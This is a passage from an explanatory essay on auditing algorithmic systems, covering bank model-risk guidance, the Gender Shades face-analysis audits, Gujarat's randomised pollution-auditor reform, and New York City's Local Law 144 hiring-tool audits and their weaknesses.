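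The guidance is advisory, but supervisors can act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion in the 2011 version. They told banks to rely on their general risk management, rather than this guidance, for generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick reports that the agencies plan to ask banks how they use such systems.

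The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A benefits department that copied this definition might have exempted Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's travel matching from review.

### What different reviewers can see

People who challenge a system differ in what they can examine and in what they stand to lose.

| Reviewer | Usual access | Who pays them | How they can get a change |
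|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validators | The model, its data and its developers | The organisation | Persuading managers |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the client and its supplier provide | Usually the client | A report, which the client may not publish |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | The public | Orders, fines or recalls |
| Researchers and journalists | Public records and results they can collect themselves | Universities, charities or news organisations | Publicity |

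Internal validators usually have the most access to a system but also depend most on the organisation. Even they may see little of a system the organisation bought from a supplier. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may withhold a model's code, data and methods, but still advises banks to monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes.

Researchers who work without the operator's consent can publish an embarrassing result, but they need a way to run the test. University of Michigan researchers could evaluate Epic's sepsis model because their hospital had the model's scores and the patients' records. Someone rejected by a hiring tool usually sees only the rejection. Researchers and journalists also get more attention for reporting a striking failure than for reporting a system that works, so the failures they publish may not be typical.

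### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that publicity can change a commercial AI system comes from a 2017 audit called Gender Shades. It tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results and named the companies.

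In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's software got the gender wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women and 8.7% of all people tested, while Kairos's error rates were 22.5% and 6.6%.

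This resembles a natural experiment, because the audit exposed some companies and not others. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much they improved without publicity, but the published figures allow a partial comparison. An error rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so each named company must have started with an error rate of at least 17.7% for darker-skinned women, and one of them with at least 30.4%. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos were still in roughly that range. If the whole industry had been improving quickly for other reasons, their error rates should have been lower.

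The comparison covers only five companies, and the first audit did not choose the ones it named at random. The companies may also have improved more on this set of photographs than on faces in general, since they knew how the researchers had tested them. Guessing gender differs from finding a suspect in a police database, so these results don't show that publicity has made wrongful arrests less likely. The companies replaced the versions that the first audit had tested, and the figures don't measure the software on sale in 2026.

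Several things made this audit unusually likely to succeed. The researchers could run the software without seeing its code. Anyone could understand the result and compare one company with its competitors. Each company could correct the fault for all its customers by releasing a new version. An agency would feel much less pressure if it used a private screener that had no competitors and that the public could not test.

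### What happens when auditors stop working for the companies they audit?

The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

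Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently did not take all the samples. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%.

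For two years, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
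- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Under the new system, the figure was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' conditions rather than from finding more honest auditors.

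About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. If the regulator assigned auditors but set the fee too low, the auditors could not afford to take the samples. The trial therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked, but not that changing who paid the auditors would have been enough by itself. The research funder 3ie reports that the regulator began changing its rules in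 response, to make audits independent.

This is hard to apply to AI. Competent auditors can reach different results about the same AI system because they define the outcome differently or use different data, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis model, whereas engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and few AI regulators have comparable powers. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is the same wherever an organisation picks and pays its own auditor, as employers do in New York City.

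### New York's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but does not set a minimum.

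For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such tool, a situation the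 study calls "null compliance". The same problem can arise inside government. City & State (2026) notes that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Auditors told researchers that some employers had paid for audits of tools that the law covered and then declined to publish them. One employer removed a published audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Withholding poor results may have been sensible legal advice, because a poor ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a successful claim could cost much more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. If employers tend to withhold bad results, the published ones will make the tools look better than they are. Only 9 of the 386 ratios collected for the study were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that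 level.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. Applicants who don't know that an employer used a tool have no reason to complain about it, and those who tried to complain may not have got through. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

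The department had also examined what 32 companies had published and identified one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had missed 94% of them. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, but it is less clear what has changed since. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) still described stricter enforcement as something that would follow if the department carried out the recommendations. No one has shown whether the law has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't find out, because they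 don't know which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits contain.

### Other states have chosen differently

Illinois sets a standard for employers' use of AI but does not require a test, which is almost the opposite of New York's approach. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI in covered employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or if it uses zip codes as a substitute for one. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. By mid-June the state had postponed its detailed rules on what the notices must contain.

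Connecticut's law, which does not take effect until October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. If someone sues an employer, courts may consider its efforts to test for bias, which may give it a reason to test its tool thoroughly. In New York, by contrast, a published test can create a legal risk. But Connecticut employers don't have to publish their tests, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the tests were any good. Illinois's law is too new to judge.

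### Can an audit make things worse?

A weak audit can mislead people who would otherwise have been cautious. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 New York audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. The law lets auditors use test data if there isn't enough data from real applicants, and some audits generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Those audits can't show how the tool treats real people. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so its published audit may contain little or no information about its own hiring.

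Missing information was more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (known selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

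Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is then a comfortable 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected only 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio is about 1.27.

Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants were divided between the groups in the same proportions as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still a large share for documents meant to show whether a tool is fair.

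Some companies nevertheless treated their audits as proof. One supplier announced that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A manager who believes such a statement may see no need for further tests, in which case the organisation would have been safer without the audit.

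The usual reply is that these are faults of particular audits and that better rules can correct them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive, keep old versions available, use a standard format and test for bias against more groups. This would make weak audits easier to find, but auditors would still depend on the companies they judge. Gujarat's reforms addressed this dependence. A city could copy them by assigning the auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the audits. The second auditor would need to collect the data again, because repeating only the calculations would expose an arithmetic mistake but not a poor choice of applicants.

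The reply is more convincing when employers have to publish their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could show the flaws in New York's audits only because they could read them, and the Comptroller could catch the city's mistakes by re-examining the same 32 companies. When an organisation keeps its audit private and announces only that it passed, outsiders cannot look for flaws in the audit or repeat the examination.
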